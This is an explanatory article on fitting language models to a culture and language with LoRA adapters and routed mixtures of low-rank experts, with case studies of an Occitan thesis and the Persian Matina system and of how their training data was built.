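# Tuning language models to a culture and language with multiple low-rank experts

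## What are low-rank experts, and what does it mean to fit a model to a culture?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most are trained mainly on English text. To make a model that suits speakers of another language and the customs and assumptions they share, developers usually adapt an existing model. One method leaves the original model unchanged and adds several small trainable modules, called low-rank experts, and a router that selects which experts to use for each input.

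Fitting a model to a culture includes teaching it social norms, which it can miss even when it writes the language fluently. Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o "Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?", which is also the title of their study of Iranian social norms. The model answered in fluent Persian that she could, though she should think about how her grandmother would react and make sure both were comfortable. This is sensible advice in many countries, but in Iran introducing an unmarried partner to the family remains taboo, especially for a woman, and nothing in the answer reflects that.

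GPT-4o was fluent in the language but lacked, or failed to use, the knowledge that the taboo exists and weighs more heavily on women. Knowing a group's customs is also different from agreeing with its values. A model could describe the taboo accurately and still advise the woman to ignore it. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the people concerned think, which varies among Iranians. The usual name for the goal, cultural alignment, loosely covers all of this. It means how closely a model's answers match the knowledge, norms or values of a stated group, so a cultural alignment score means little unless we know which of these it measures.

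A model that is better at a language does not reliably fit its culture better. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that as multilingual ability improved across successive models from Google's Gemma family and from OpenAI, agreement with local survey answers rose in some languages, including Portuguese, but not consistently in others. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of short scenes, in which a person either follows or breaks an Iranian custom. Llama 3.1-8B, a general model from Meta, correctly rejected 73 per cent of the violations. Dorna2-8B, the same model trained further on Persian text, rejected only 30 per cent, while its acceptance of proper behaviour rose from 63 to 91 per cent. The extra Persian training seems to have made the model more likely to approve of anything that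 sounded Persian. This is only one pair of models, but the comparison is fairly clean. Across all seven models, accuracy was also about 21 points lower on questions that required applying a cultural fact to a situation than on questions that asked for the fact itself.

Knowledge also differs from values. Le Bellier (2026), in *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues*, argues that common-sense knowledge, such as which side of the road people drive on, is likely to hold for everybody in a cultural group, whereas norms and values vary with region, age, gender and individual opinion. Grouping people by country may therefore be reasonable for facts but work poorly for values.

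### A small change to a large matrix

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the vector by multiplying it by weight matrices, which are grids of numbers learned during the original training. If x is the incoming vector and W₀ is a weight matrix, the result is h = W₀x. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million, and a model contains many such matrices.

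Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them, and the outcome is a second model as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has since become one of the most common ways of adapting large models. It freezes W₀ and learns only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The base model is the pretrained model, whose weights stay frozen. The adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r, the rank, is a small number that the developer picks. A acts first, reducing the 4,096 input numbers to r numbers. B expands those back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to W₀'s output as a correction. The rank limits how many separate features of the input the adapter can respond to. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r keeps that strength roughly steady when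 the rank changes. At the start, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. Training then changes only A and B.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights in an adapter for one matrix as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 gives 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 trainable weights, about 0.4 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million. Rank 128 gives 1,048,576, or one sixteenth.

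Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) rests on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task fits into a few dimensions. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide, but they tested tasks such as summarising a chat or turning a question into a database query. Those experiments can't settle whether a language or a body of customs requires an equally small change. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning on complex tasks. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 LoRA variants and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matched or beat most of them. The learning rate, the size of each training step, mattered more than any other setting. When an elaborate arrangement of adapters beats a single one, the result may therefore depend on how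 carefully the researchers tuned the single one.

### Experts and routers

Because adapters are small, one base model can support many of them. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with about 35 terabytes as full copies, and that switching between them requires only subtracting one BA and adding another. When several adapters share a base model, researchers call each one an expert. An expert is a set of thin matrices that specializes in whatever its training examples had in common, such as a language, a country, a subject like cooking, or a task like translation. A router chooses among the experts. It may pick one for a whole prompt or blend several afresh for each token. Matina, a Persian system from 2025, has five experts and uses a separate text classifier as its router.

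### Three kinds of training

The formula fixes only where learning can happen. What the adapter learns depends on the training, which for a new language or culture commonly has up to three stages.

Continued pretraining trains a model on new text with the same task it first learned from, predicting the next token, and is the natural stage for it to pick up vocabulary and facts. Akhlaghi, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025), in *Persian-Phi*, used it to teach Persian to Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model of 3.8 billion weights that knew essentially only English. The model's vocabulary had no proper Persian entries and broke Persian words into single letters, so they first added 4,921 new tokens, which shortened one simple sentence from 30 tokens to 14. They then warmed the model up on children's stories in alternating Persian and English, using adapters of rank 4 to disturb its English as little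 as possible. After that, they trained it on the main body of text, filtered Persian web pages and Wikipedia, with adapters of higher rank. The vectors for the new tokens needed full training rather than low-rank updates.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers developers want to a set of example prompts. In a Persian example, *Matina* (Hosseinbeigi, Seif Kashani et al., 2025) trained its cooking expert on 93,328 instructions, masking the prompts so that the model learned only from its errors on the answers. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what a good reply looks like, but it has no direct way to show that another, equally fluent reply would be wrong.

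Preference optimisation supplies that contrast. Each example holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The Persian custom of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness, shows why this method suits cultural norms. In one scene from *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), a taxi driver in Iran ends the ride with "Be my guest this time." The passenger should refuse and insist on paying. Accepting with warm thanks is an ideal rejected answer because it is courteous by most standards but wrong under taarof. Ordinary measures of politeness miss this error. A general politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, yet only 41.7 per cent met Iranian expectations where taarof was due. For training, Gohari Sadr and colleagues had GPT-4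 write pairs of appropriate and inappropriate replies, then filtered them by hand.

Someone has to choose the preferred answer in each preference pair, and those choices can teach a model opinions as well as manners, because the method doesn't distinguish a rule of etiquette from a view on divorce.

### The World Values Survey

Questions about values, unlike questions about etiquette, often have no correct answer to train or test against. Many researchers have therefore used the World Values Survey (WVS), which records what people in different countries say they believe. It has surveyed nationally representative samples in more than 90 countries since 1981, with questions about religion, gender roles, democracy, work and other topics. The most recent of its seven waves covers 2017 to 2022.

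Much of its appeal comes from its format. As Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) point out in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the questions are standardised and multiple-choice, so a researcher can put the same question to a model and compare the result with the share of people who chose each option. Some other instruments provide less detailed data. The questionnaire that grew out of Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures, for instance, yields only summary scores for a country once the whole form is complete. Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) identify this as an obstacle to using it for ordinary training in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*.

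A common measure for this comparison is the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. Suppose a question has four ordered answers, chosen by 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a country's people. If a model always gives the first answer, matching the country would mean moving 30 per cent of the model's answers by one step, 20 per cent by two and 10 per cent by three, for a total of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. Dividing by three, the greatest distance possible on this scale, gives 0.33. A move from "strongly agree" to "agree" rightly adds less to the distance than a move from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

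The survey soon became a standard test. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) tabulates earlier work of this kind, including WorldValuesBench, a 2024 benchmark drawn from the survey's seventh wave. The best model tested on that benchmark, GPT-3.5, came within a distance of 0.2 of the human answers on fewer than three-quarters of the questions. Researchers have also trained models on WVS answers. There is disagreement about how far a survey built for people can reveal anything stable about a model.

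### Why tune at all?

One reason to tune a model to a culture is that several studies have found that models, by default, answer value questions much as people in Western countries do, whoever is asking. Tao and colleagues reported this in 2024 for five GPT models, which landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a well-known map of cultural values. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test with twelve American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese models. All ten that gave enough answers to place fell in the self-expression half of the map, though their exact positions were noisy. The common explanation is that English dominates the training text. This is plausible, but Nguyen and Ahmad caution that the positions owe at least as much to the survey instrument.

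Models' advice shows a similar lean. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage and a career that parents oppose, framed as coming from users in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than WVS answers from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers. The direction of these results deserves more trust than their size, because two other language models scored the advice and the survey items only roughly match the dilemmas. For example, the study uses attitudes to divorce as a proxy for attitudes to arranged marriage.

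The easiest remedy is to tell the model which country to consider. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tried this on four models with 101 WVS questions, using the distance described above wherever the answers had an order. For GPT-5.4, asking in the local language made no useful difference. Asking it to answer as a person from the country cut the average gap from 0.344 to 0.313, and asking it to predict what such a person would answer cut it from 0.343 to 0.270. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap changed by only about 0.02 with either prompt. The gains were mostly on conspicuous topics such as religion and gender roles, while trust in institutions and views of democracy remained hard to match. We should not expect the gap to reach zero, because each model gave a single answer while a population gives a range of answers. In the invented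 example above, even the best single answer scores 0.27.

A prompt of this sort also cannot bring out a custom that the training text never mentioned. As Le Bellier observes, it assumes that the model has already acquired the cultural knowledge and needs only a cue to use it. That assumption sometimes holds surprisingly well. Masoud and colleagues froze all of a model's weights and optimised a short string of artificial tokens placed before each question. For one small model, accuracy on questions about Saudi culture rose from 26 to 47 per cent, and they attribute such gains to knowledge the model already had. When the model lacks the knowledge, a developer can look up documents and paste them into the prompt, but this makes each answer slower and more expensive. Training an adapter instead puts the information into new weights. It also spares users from stating their culture with every question,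 provided the system has some other way of telling which adapter to apply.

Tuning does not always help. On a test of Persian culture in *PerCul* (2025), two models with extra Persian training, PersianMind and an earlier Dorna, did worse than their base models, perhaps because of poor training data. Gains for one group may also come at another's expense. Czolgowski and Iyasele took the five demographic groups whose survey answers a Polish model, Bielik-11B, matched worst, and trained a LoRA adapter on fewer than 1,200 examples. Training took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor and reduced the measured misalignment by 16.8 per cent, with improvement in all five groups. The worst-matched groups had been elderly Americans, but after training they were an entirely different set, elderly Chinese. Giving each group its own adapter is one possible response, but the system then has to choose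 among them.

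## How does a model combine several low-rank experts?

The simplest way to combine adapters is to add all of them to the base model at once, but this works badly. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts*, found that Flan-T5, a Google language model, produced disordered output with four or more adapters added. Scaling the adapters down so that their weights summed to 1 kept the output coherent but diluted what each adapter had learned. A router avoids this by changing the weights to suit the input.

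Most of these systems use some version of one equation. For a frozen matrix W₀ with several experts attached, the output is

h = W₀x + Σᵢ gᵢBᵢAᵢx

Here BᵢAᵢx is the correction from expert i (with the scaling constant α/r folded in), gᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert, and Σ adds up the weighted corrections. The base model's own output, W₀x, is always included in full, so if every weight were zero, the result would be the base model. Designs differ mainly in how they set the weights and train the experts.

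### From scores to weights

A typical router is a small trainable matrix that turns the vector for a token into one score per expert. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If experts for cooking, travel and translation have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

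A system can use these weights unchanged, so every expert contributes. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review, calls this soft merging. Top-k routing keeps only the k highest weights and usually rescales them to add up to 1 again. Hard routing gives all the weight to a single expert.

| Rule | Cooking | Travel | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft merging | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
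| Top-2 routing | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Hard routing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The difference matters when a prompt covers two subjects, such as which local dishes someone could cook on a camping stove in northern Iran and how to get there from Tehran. If hard routing scores the whole prompt 2 for cooking, 1 for travel and 0 for a third expert, it applies only the cooking expert, even to the question about directions. It would do the same if the travel expert scored 1.99. The directions then depend on the base model's original training and any travel advice in the cooking expert's training data. Matina's classifier uses hard routing.

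Top-2 routing usually scores the experts separately for each token in each layer. The weights might be 0.73 for cooking and 0.27 for travel at the word "dishes", and the reverse at "Tehran", so each half of the question can reach a suitable expert. However, the model adds the experts' corrections as vectors, so two that point in opposite directions partly cancel. Experts that learn alongside their router also may not divide the work by subject, and one might specialise in punctuation or verbs instead.

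Top-k routing also uses the same number of experts for an easy token as for an ambiguous one. *LD-MoLE* (Zhuang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed k with a learned rule that varies the number of active experts by token and by layer.

### What the router reads

Routers most commonly take a token's vector as input, but MoLE, designed by Wu and colleagues, uses the adapters' outputs. All the adapters run first. A gate in each block of the model (one of its repeated processing stages) then joins their outputs for the entire input into one long vector and computes a weight for each adapter. The weights therefore vary between blocks but are the same for every token. In tests on an image generator, using one gate per layer or per block produced images that matched the text prompts better than using a single gate for the whole network or a separate gate for every matrix. Wu and colleagues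 suspect that a separate gate for every matrix breaks up parts of an adapter that belong together.

Language labels can guide the router too. In *MoE-LPR*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues extended a small model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, to Greek, Hungarian and Turkish. Their experts were full copies of part of the network rather than low-rank adapters, but the routing method would work with either. They first trained five new experts and a router on the three new languages. Although the original weights stayed frozen, the model's average score in English, Chinese and Spanish fell from 54.0 to 47.1, because the router had not been trained on those languages and sent their tokens to the wrong experts. They then retrained only the router, on a small sample of all six languages, with a penalty whenever it failed to send an English, Chinese or Spanish token to the original frozen expert. The average recovered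 to 52.1, so a model can evidently lose a skill through bad routing even when the weights behind that skill are intact.

The labels were necessary only during training, since the router afterwards identified the language from the tokens. Culture is harder to identify this way because people from several countries may type the same English question, and its tokens don't indicate which country's norms apply. Some later systems therefore route by a profile of the user.

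### Routing by token and by sentence

*HMoRA* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines token-level routing, which can respond to a single word, with sentence-level routing, which keeps one set of weights for the whole input. It builds on earlier evidence that a model's shallow layers, the ones nearest the input, mostly handle features of individual tokens, while deeper layers handle meaning. For example, a shallow layer might need to distinguish a noun from a verb, and a deep one a translation request from a maths problem.

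HMoRA therefore has two routers. A token router scores each token in the usual way. A task router works from a summary of the whole prompt, which a small additional network produces once per prompt. The final weights in each layer are a blend:

g = s × g_task + (1 − s) × g_token

The share s rises with depth along an S-shaped curve whose steepness and midpoint the developer sets. With one plausible choice of settings, the task router would supply 12 per cent of the blend at the bottom of the network, 50 per cent in the middle and 88 per cent at the top, so both kinds of routing operate throughout. Liao and colleagues found that increasing the share with depth improved performance. The task router needs no task labels, so users don't have to label their prompts.

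Other designs also vary by layer. *Hybrid Routing for a Mixture of LoRA Experts* describes a system in which the lower layers compare experts with one another and the higher layers compare tokens with experts. Earlier work had given deeper layers more experts than shallow ones, and *Rank Also Matters* (2025) proposed varying the experts' rank by layer as well.

### Training experts apart or together

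The 2024 designs were of two kinds. In the first, which includes MoLE, developers train each adapter separately, freeze it, and then train only the gates. This preserves what each adapter has learned and makes the system modular, so a developer can switch off an unwanted adapter and redistribute its weight among the rest without retraining. For cultural tuning, separate teams could each build an adapter for the community they know. So far, the approach has shown limits with many adapters. On a set of reasoning tasks, MoLE's score rose from 36.6 with 8 adapters to 39.4 with 48, then fell to 38.5 with 128.

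The second group of methods trains the experts and the router together on a mixed set of examples. *MixLoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) follows the design of Mixtral, a large model built with experts from the start. Each layer of a language model contains an attention part, in which tokens draw information from one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. MixLoRA places its experts in the feed-forward part and uses top-2 routing for every token in every layer. It also adds ordinary adapters, with no router, to the attention part, which gave a higher average score than using the experts alone.

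Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *HydraLoRA*, also trained experts and router together, but asked whether the experts needed to be fully separate. They trained individual adapters on three kinds of task (summarisation, question answering and information extraction) and compared the resulting matrices. The A matrices, which compress the input, came out nearly alike. The B matrices, which expand it again, were clearly distinct. HydraLoRA therefore has a single A matrix that all the experts share and a separate B matrix for each:

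h = W₀x + Σᵢ gᵢBᵢAx

For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, four ordinary experts of rank 8 have 262,144 weights. Sharing one A matrix among them reduces this by 37.5 per cent, to 163,840. Every B matrix contributes to each output in proportion to its softmax weight. Tian and colleagues interpret A as holding what the tasks have in common and B as holding what sets them apart. The evidence for this interpretation is thin, though it would be attractive for neighbouring cultures. Tian and colleagues suspect that the contrast between A and B comes from how training begins, with random numbers in A and zeros in B. A matrices that start out alike and change little would also look alike at the end.

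With joint training, adding an expert later may mean training all of them again. *LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports both joint training and the use of separately trained adapters. Developers can train the experts together by hard routing, which fixes each expert's specialisation in advance by sending, for example, every token of a medical example to the medical expert, or they can download finished adapters and freeze them. In one experiment with five adapters from a public collection, about 2,000 mixed examples were enough to train the router, and these did not have to come from the adapters' own training data. LoRA-Mixer also moves the experts from the feed-forward part to the attention part's input and output matrices. When the system is in use, it applies top-k routing, though Li and colleagues concede that a fixed k may suit ambiguous inputs poorly.

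### Router collapse

Routers tend to concentrate weight on a few experts, a problem called router collapse. If one expert does well early in training, the router gives it more weight. When the experts are also being trained, that expert then receives more of the training signal, improves faster and gains still more weight. Under top-k routing, an expert that is never selected learns nothing. Wu and colleagues observed collapse even when the adapters were frozen and only the gates were trained. One of the three adapters ended up with 68 per cent of the weight.

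The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that training tries to keep low alongside the ordinary prediction error. MixLoRA uses this version:

penalty = a × N × Σᵢ FᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, Fᵢ is the fraction of tokens for which expert i ranks first, and Pᵢ is its average weight. The constant a, set to 0.01, keeps the penalty from overwhelming the main objective. With three equally used experts, every F and P is one third, and N × ΣFᵢPᵢ is 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1. If one expert ranks first for every token and receives all the weight, the result is 3. MoLE uses a different formula for the same purpose, and its penalty slightly raised average accuracy on five language-inference datasets, from 77.6 per cent to 78.1 per cent.

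However, a balanced router is not necessarily useful. A router that gives all three experts a weight of one third on every token has a penalty of 1, the same as a router that sends each token to only one expert and uses all three equally often. Liao and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. Without a balancing penalty, the shallow layers spread their weights almost evenly, while the deeper layers overused a few experts. The standard penalty reduced the overuse but made the routing less decisive.

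HMoRA's own loss separates the two cases using entropy, which measures how evenly weights are spread. Entropy is zero when one expert has all the weight and highest when all experts have equal weight. The loss rewards high entropy in the weights averaged over many tokens, so that all experts get used, and low entropy in each individual decision, so that the router concentrates weight on few experts. The first entropy minus the average of the second is 0 for the indecisive router and 1.10, the maximum for three experts, for the decisive one. Liao and colleagues had to cap both parts because increasing this difference without limit made the model worse.

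LoRA-Mixer adds an entropy term for the same reason, and Li and colleagues measured its effect with different amounts of router training data. With 2,000 examples, the average score over seven tasks was 79.3 with the entropy term and 77.3 with the standard penalty alone. With 4,000 examples, the standard penalty alone scored slightly higher, and with 10,000, adding the entropy term raised the score by only 0.4 points. So the choice of loss matters most when examples are scarce, as they usually are for a small language.

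### Memory and running cost

Hard and top-k routing need about the same memory, because any expert might be used and all of them have to be available. Low-rank experts take little memory. Five experts of rank 8 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix hold 327,680 weights in total, about 2 per cent of the number in the matrix. With full-sized experts, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues' model grew from 1.8 billion weights to 5.8 billion, although only 2.6 billion were active for any one token.

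The amount of computation needed at run time differs more. With hard routing, the system can add the chosen expert's BA to W₀ before it starts writing, and the model then runs exactly as fast as the base model. Without this merging, even a single adapter adds computation, as He and colleagues point out. Merging is less convenient for a service with many simultaneous users, because their prompts may need different experts. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one solution, Fast LoRA, which lets each request in a batch use its own adapter.

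Developers can't merge the experts under top-k routing if the routing weights change with every token, so the model has to run the router and k experts separately in each layer. In the example above, top-2 routing uses 131,072 expert weights per token, compared with 65,536 for one unmerged expert. Soft merging uses all 327,680, and it needs more computation with each added expert.

MixLoRA needs more computation than one would expect from these numbers, because each expert includes its own pass through the frozen feed-forward part. Top-2 routing would roughly double that work. In Llama models, however, two of the three frozen matrices in this part receive the same input whichever expert is active, so Li and colleagues computed those results once and shared them between experts. This cut the processing time per token by about 30 per cent.

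The number of trainable weights can also be a poor guide to training speed. Liao and colleagues timed 1,000 training steps of HMoRA at 1,619 seconds. Sharing the A matrix, as in HydraLoRA, removed more than a quarter of the trainable weights but saved only 22 seconds, while sharing routers between matrices removed almost no weights and saved 284 seconds.

### Three experts for Occitan

In *Romance-MoLE*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, Goga (2026) applied several of these ideas to Occitan, a Romance language of southern France whose dialects are severely endangered. After cleaning, Goga's Occitan web text came to only about 48 million tokens, in a mixture of dialects. Goga chose one dialect, Languedocien, and drew on French and Catalan, two related languages with more resources.

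The base model was Llama-3.1-Carballo, an 8-billion-weight model with extensive training in Galician, Catalan and Portuguese. Goga added Occitan words to its vocabulary, trained one adapter on French and another on Catalan, and merged the two as the starting point for an Occitan adapter. Goga trained this third adapter on the web text, then on Languedocien examples written by Google's Gemini models. Goga then froze all three adapters and trained a router of about 400,000 weights. As in HMoRA, the early layers weight the experts separately for each token and the later layers use one set of weights for the whole sequence, but here the switch is abrupt, after the eighth layer. During training, Goga used language labels to teach the router which expert belonged to which language.

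The thesis reports a gain of 14.57 points in translation into Occitan on chrF++, a 100-point measure of how much a translation overlaps with a reference version in short runs of characters. The abstract credits this gain to Romance-MoLE, but it came from the Occitan adapter alone, before any routing, so it provides no evidence for using several experts. That adapter scored 45.45 on translation from French, against 30.88 for the baseline, a single adapter trained in one stage on the web text. The comparison shows the combined effect of the new vocabulary, the starting point taken from related languages and the synthetic examples, but it can't separate them.

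The routed model's results are more modest. It scored 44.70 from French into Occitan, slightly below the adapter alone, and 43.75 from Catalan into Occitan, above the adapter's 41.34. Routing mainly restored performance in the other languages. Translation from Occitan into French rose from 41.43 to 58.06, although an adapter trained only for Occitan is a weak baseline for translation into French. From French into Catalan, however, the routed model scored 34.02, below the Occitan adapter's 37.28.

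The router's weights, which Goga recorded, help to explain the trouble with Catalan. When the model translated into Occitan or French, the expert for that language received the most weight. When it translated into Catalan, most of the weight went instead to the expert for the source language, whether Occitan or French. Goga attributes this to the closeness of Catalan and Occitan and to the amount of Catalan already in the base model. The load-balancing penalty may also have contributed. Half of the router's training examples were French and a quarter each were Catalan and Occitan, so sending every example to the right expert would have incurred a higher penalty than using all three equally.

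Token-level routing caused a different problem. The router could switch experts in the middle of a word, sending the stem of an Occitan verb through the French expert and the ending through the Catalan one, which produced a form that exists in neither language. In other cases, an Occitan or Catalan prompt produced fluent French. Goga reduced these errors by sharpening the weights, which means dividing the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.25, which Goga used in one test, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.98, 0.02 and almost nothing. After sharpening, the Occitan expert received about 89 per cent of the weight on an Occitan prompt, and the model answered in Occitan. The evidence for this improvement is a handful of sample outputs, in which the mixture worked best when it came close to choosing a single expert.

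## How was a Persian model built from five experts?

Matina is designed to choose a single expert. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues, most of them at universities in Tehran, published it in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They built it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that can already follow instructions. They picked this model because its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has more Persian entries than the tokenizers of Mixtral or earlier Llama models.

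Three of the five experts cover subjects that the team considers representative of Iranian culture. The culinary expert handles recipes, ingredients and techniques, and the tourism expert handles sights, itineraries and places to stay. The socio-cultural expert handles norms, values and beliefs, and the team's stated aim was for its answers to be balanced and free of political and religious prejudice. The other two experts handle tasks that Persian speakers need. One translates between English and Persian, and the other summarises text, which language models still did poorly in Persian.

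There is a practical case for starting with food and travel. Barati, Amiri and Faili (2025) argue in *SearchInstruct*, a companion paper by two members of the Matina team and a colleague, that existing models cover many details of Iran's regional customs and historical sites thinly or not at all. Developers can also look up facts about these subjects. Poetry and humour have no expert of their own, and Hosseinbeigi and colleagues concede that three subjects can't cover Persian culture.

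### Where the training examples came from

The team assembled about 727,500 examples, of which 156,200 came from public datasets. Language models wrote or translated most of the rest, usually with a source text in the prompt to make invented facts less likely.

| Method | Culinary | Tourism | Socio-cultural | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-based | 48,322 | 32,854 | 30,720 | – | 10,000 |
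| Multi-turn dialogue | 24,148 | 15,660 | – | – | – |
| Evol-Instruct | 53,322 | – | 29,140 | – | – |
| SearchInstruct | 8,932 | 7,560 | – | – | – |
| Keyword-based | – | – | 30,660 | – | – |
| Translation-based | – | – | – | 280,000 | – |
| Public datasets | – | – | – | 63,000 | 93,200 |

Most of the cultural examples came from books and websites. The team cut these documents into short sections, and language models turned each section into questions and answers. The team prompted the models in different ways, either asking them to extract the pairs directly or giving them sample instructions to imitate or a human role to play. Another model, acting as a subject expert, revised the answers. The team then scored the instructions on qualities such as clarity, complexity and whether a question made sense without its source. Finally, models rewrote 75 per cent of the questions in informal Persian,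 which is closer to how people type.

The documents for the socio-cultural expert included books on cultural, social and religious norms. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote three question-and-answer pairs for each section and was told not to mention the author or the author's opinion. Leaving these out lets the questions stand alone but removes the attribution. If one writer holds that a young couple should live near the husband's parents, the resulting example presents that view simply as the answer.

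Two copies of GPT-4o-mini generated the dialogues, each three to five exchanges long. One copy played an expert, such as a chef, and the other played a user with a particular need, such as a student in a dormitory with one pot or someone with diabetes looking for low-sugar dishes. The dialogues vary in quality. In one published sample, about a soup of mung beans and tarkhineh (dried, fermented wheat and yoghurt), the chef first gives the total cooking time as ten minutes and later as fifteen.

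Evol-Instruct is an existing method in which a language model rewrites instructions to make them more complex or more varied. For Matina, GPT-4o-mini made the rewritten instructions conversational and answered them from the source text. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues also mention 49,480 tourism examples made this way, but the cell for them in the paper's data table is blank. The other three tourism entries add up to 56,074, the number of examples used to fine-tune the tourism expert, so the 49,480 were probably left out of training.

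SearchInstruct came later, to fix weaknesses in early Matina models. According to Barati and colleagues, human testers found that these models did badly when asked to list several examples, respond to an imagined situation or recommend something within personal limits. Documents rarely contain such requests. For example, a traveller may ask for a winter trip to somewhere warm and uncrowded with eco-lodges, but that question wouldn't appear in a guidebook.

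The method starts with seed questions from people, some of whom used a language model for ideas. One seed asks how to rescue fesenjan, a walnut and pomegranate stew, that has turned out too sour. A language model produces variations on the seeds and rewrites each one as a search query. A search retrieves relevant pages, a filter removes advertisements and other noise, and a model writes an answer using only what remains. The training example contains the question and answer but not the pages, so the expert has to learn the facts rather than look them up.

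The team repeated this process three times, targeting faults found in the previous round. The rounds yielded 4,273, 2,886 and 1,773 examples for cooking, and 3,932, 2,378 and 1,250 for tourism. Five annotators then wrote 100 new questions for a blind comparison, and the version with the extra data did better in the areas that had been weak. The comparison shows that the extra data helped, but the older version was given no other data in its place, so any 16,000 well-targeted examples might have helped as much.

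GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated two English instruction collections, Orca and UltraChat, into Persian, and the team turned the pairs into 280,000 translation exercises. Another 63,000 came from public datasets. About four in five of the examples therefore use Persian written by an OpenAI model, and the translation expert is likely to learn any awkward phrasing in it.

### Preferred and rejected answers about social norms

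The team used preference pairs to teach the socio-cultural expert to answer questions, with no separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. The pairs were built partly from keywords, which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the base model, extracted from text the team had collected from political and social websites. The team prompted it to act as an Iranian who could think in any language but speak only Persian, and to pick keywords that could lead to challenging questions. A model then wrote questions about each keyword. Because these tended to have the same form, the team used a further prompt to elicit requests for lists, opinions or disagreement, and to ban *āyā*, the word that opens many yes-or-no questions in Persian.

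Llama-3.1-70B also wrote the rejected answers, this time playing roles biased towards non-Iranian perspectives. For the question about introducing a boyfriend to a grandmother, a rejected answer might give relaxed advice like GPT-4o's, and the preferred answer might explain the taboo. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues call the preferred answers "gold" but do not say who or what wrote them.

This produced 35,000 pairs. Human evaluators corrected them, rated each from 1 (low quality or incorrect) to 5 (high quality and accurate), and kept the 30,660 that scored at least 3, discarding about one in eight. Filtering by this score can remove wrong or clumsy answers, but the score doesn't measure whether most Iranians would agree with the answers that remain. That depends on who the evaluators were and what they counted as accurate.

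The corrections may also have given the model a shortcut. The evaluators removed non-Persian text from the preferred answers, but the paper doesn't mention cleaning the rejected ones. If English words remained in the rejected answers, the model could tell some of them from the preferred answers by the English alone and learn less about the norms.

Another 30,720 examples came from the books and other documents. According to the paper, the team generated the rejected answers for these by giving Llama-3.1-70B an *Iranian* persona. This may be a slip for "non-Iranian". It could also be deliberate, since a model imitating an Iranian without the source text may well produce a caricature, and training against that would be useful. But then the document pairs would steer the expert away from Llama's idea of an Iranian, while the keyword pairs would steer it away from foreign views. The paper does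 not explain how the remaining 29,140 examples, from Evol-Instruct, got their rejected answers.

The culinary expert also trained on preference pairs, which mainly taught it how to lay out its answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced the preferred versions by reformatting answers, for example by putting ingredients in tables. The fine-tuned culinary expert produced the rejected versions.

### Training the experts

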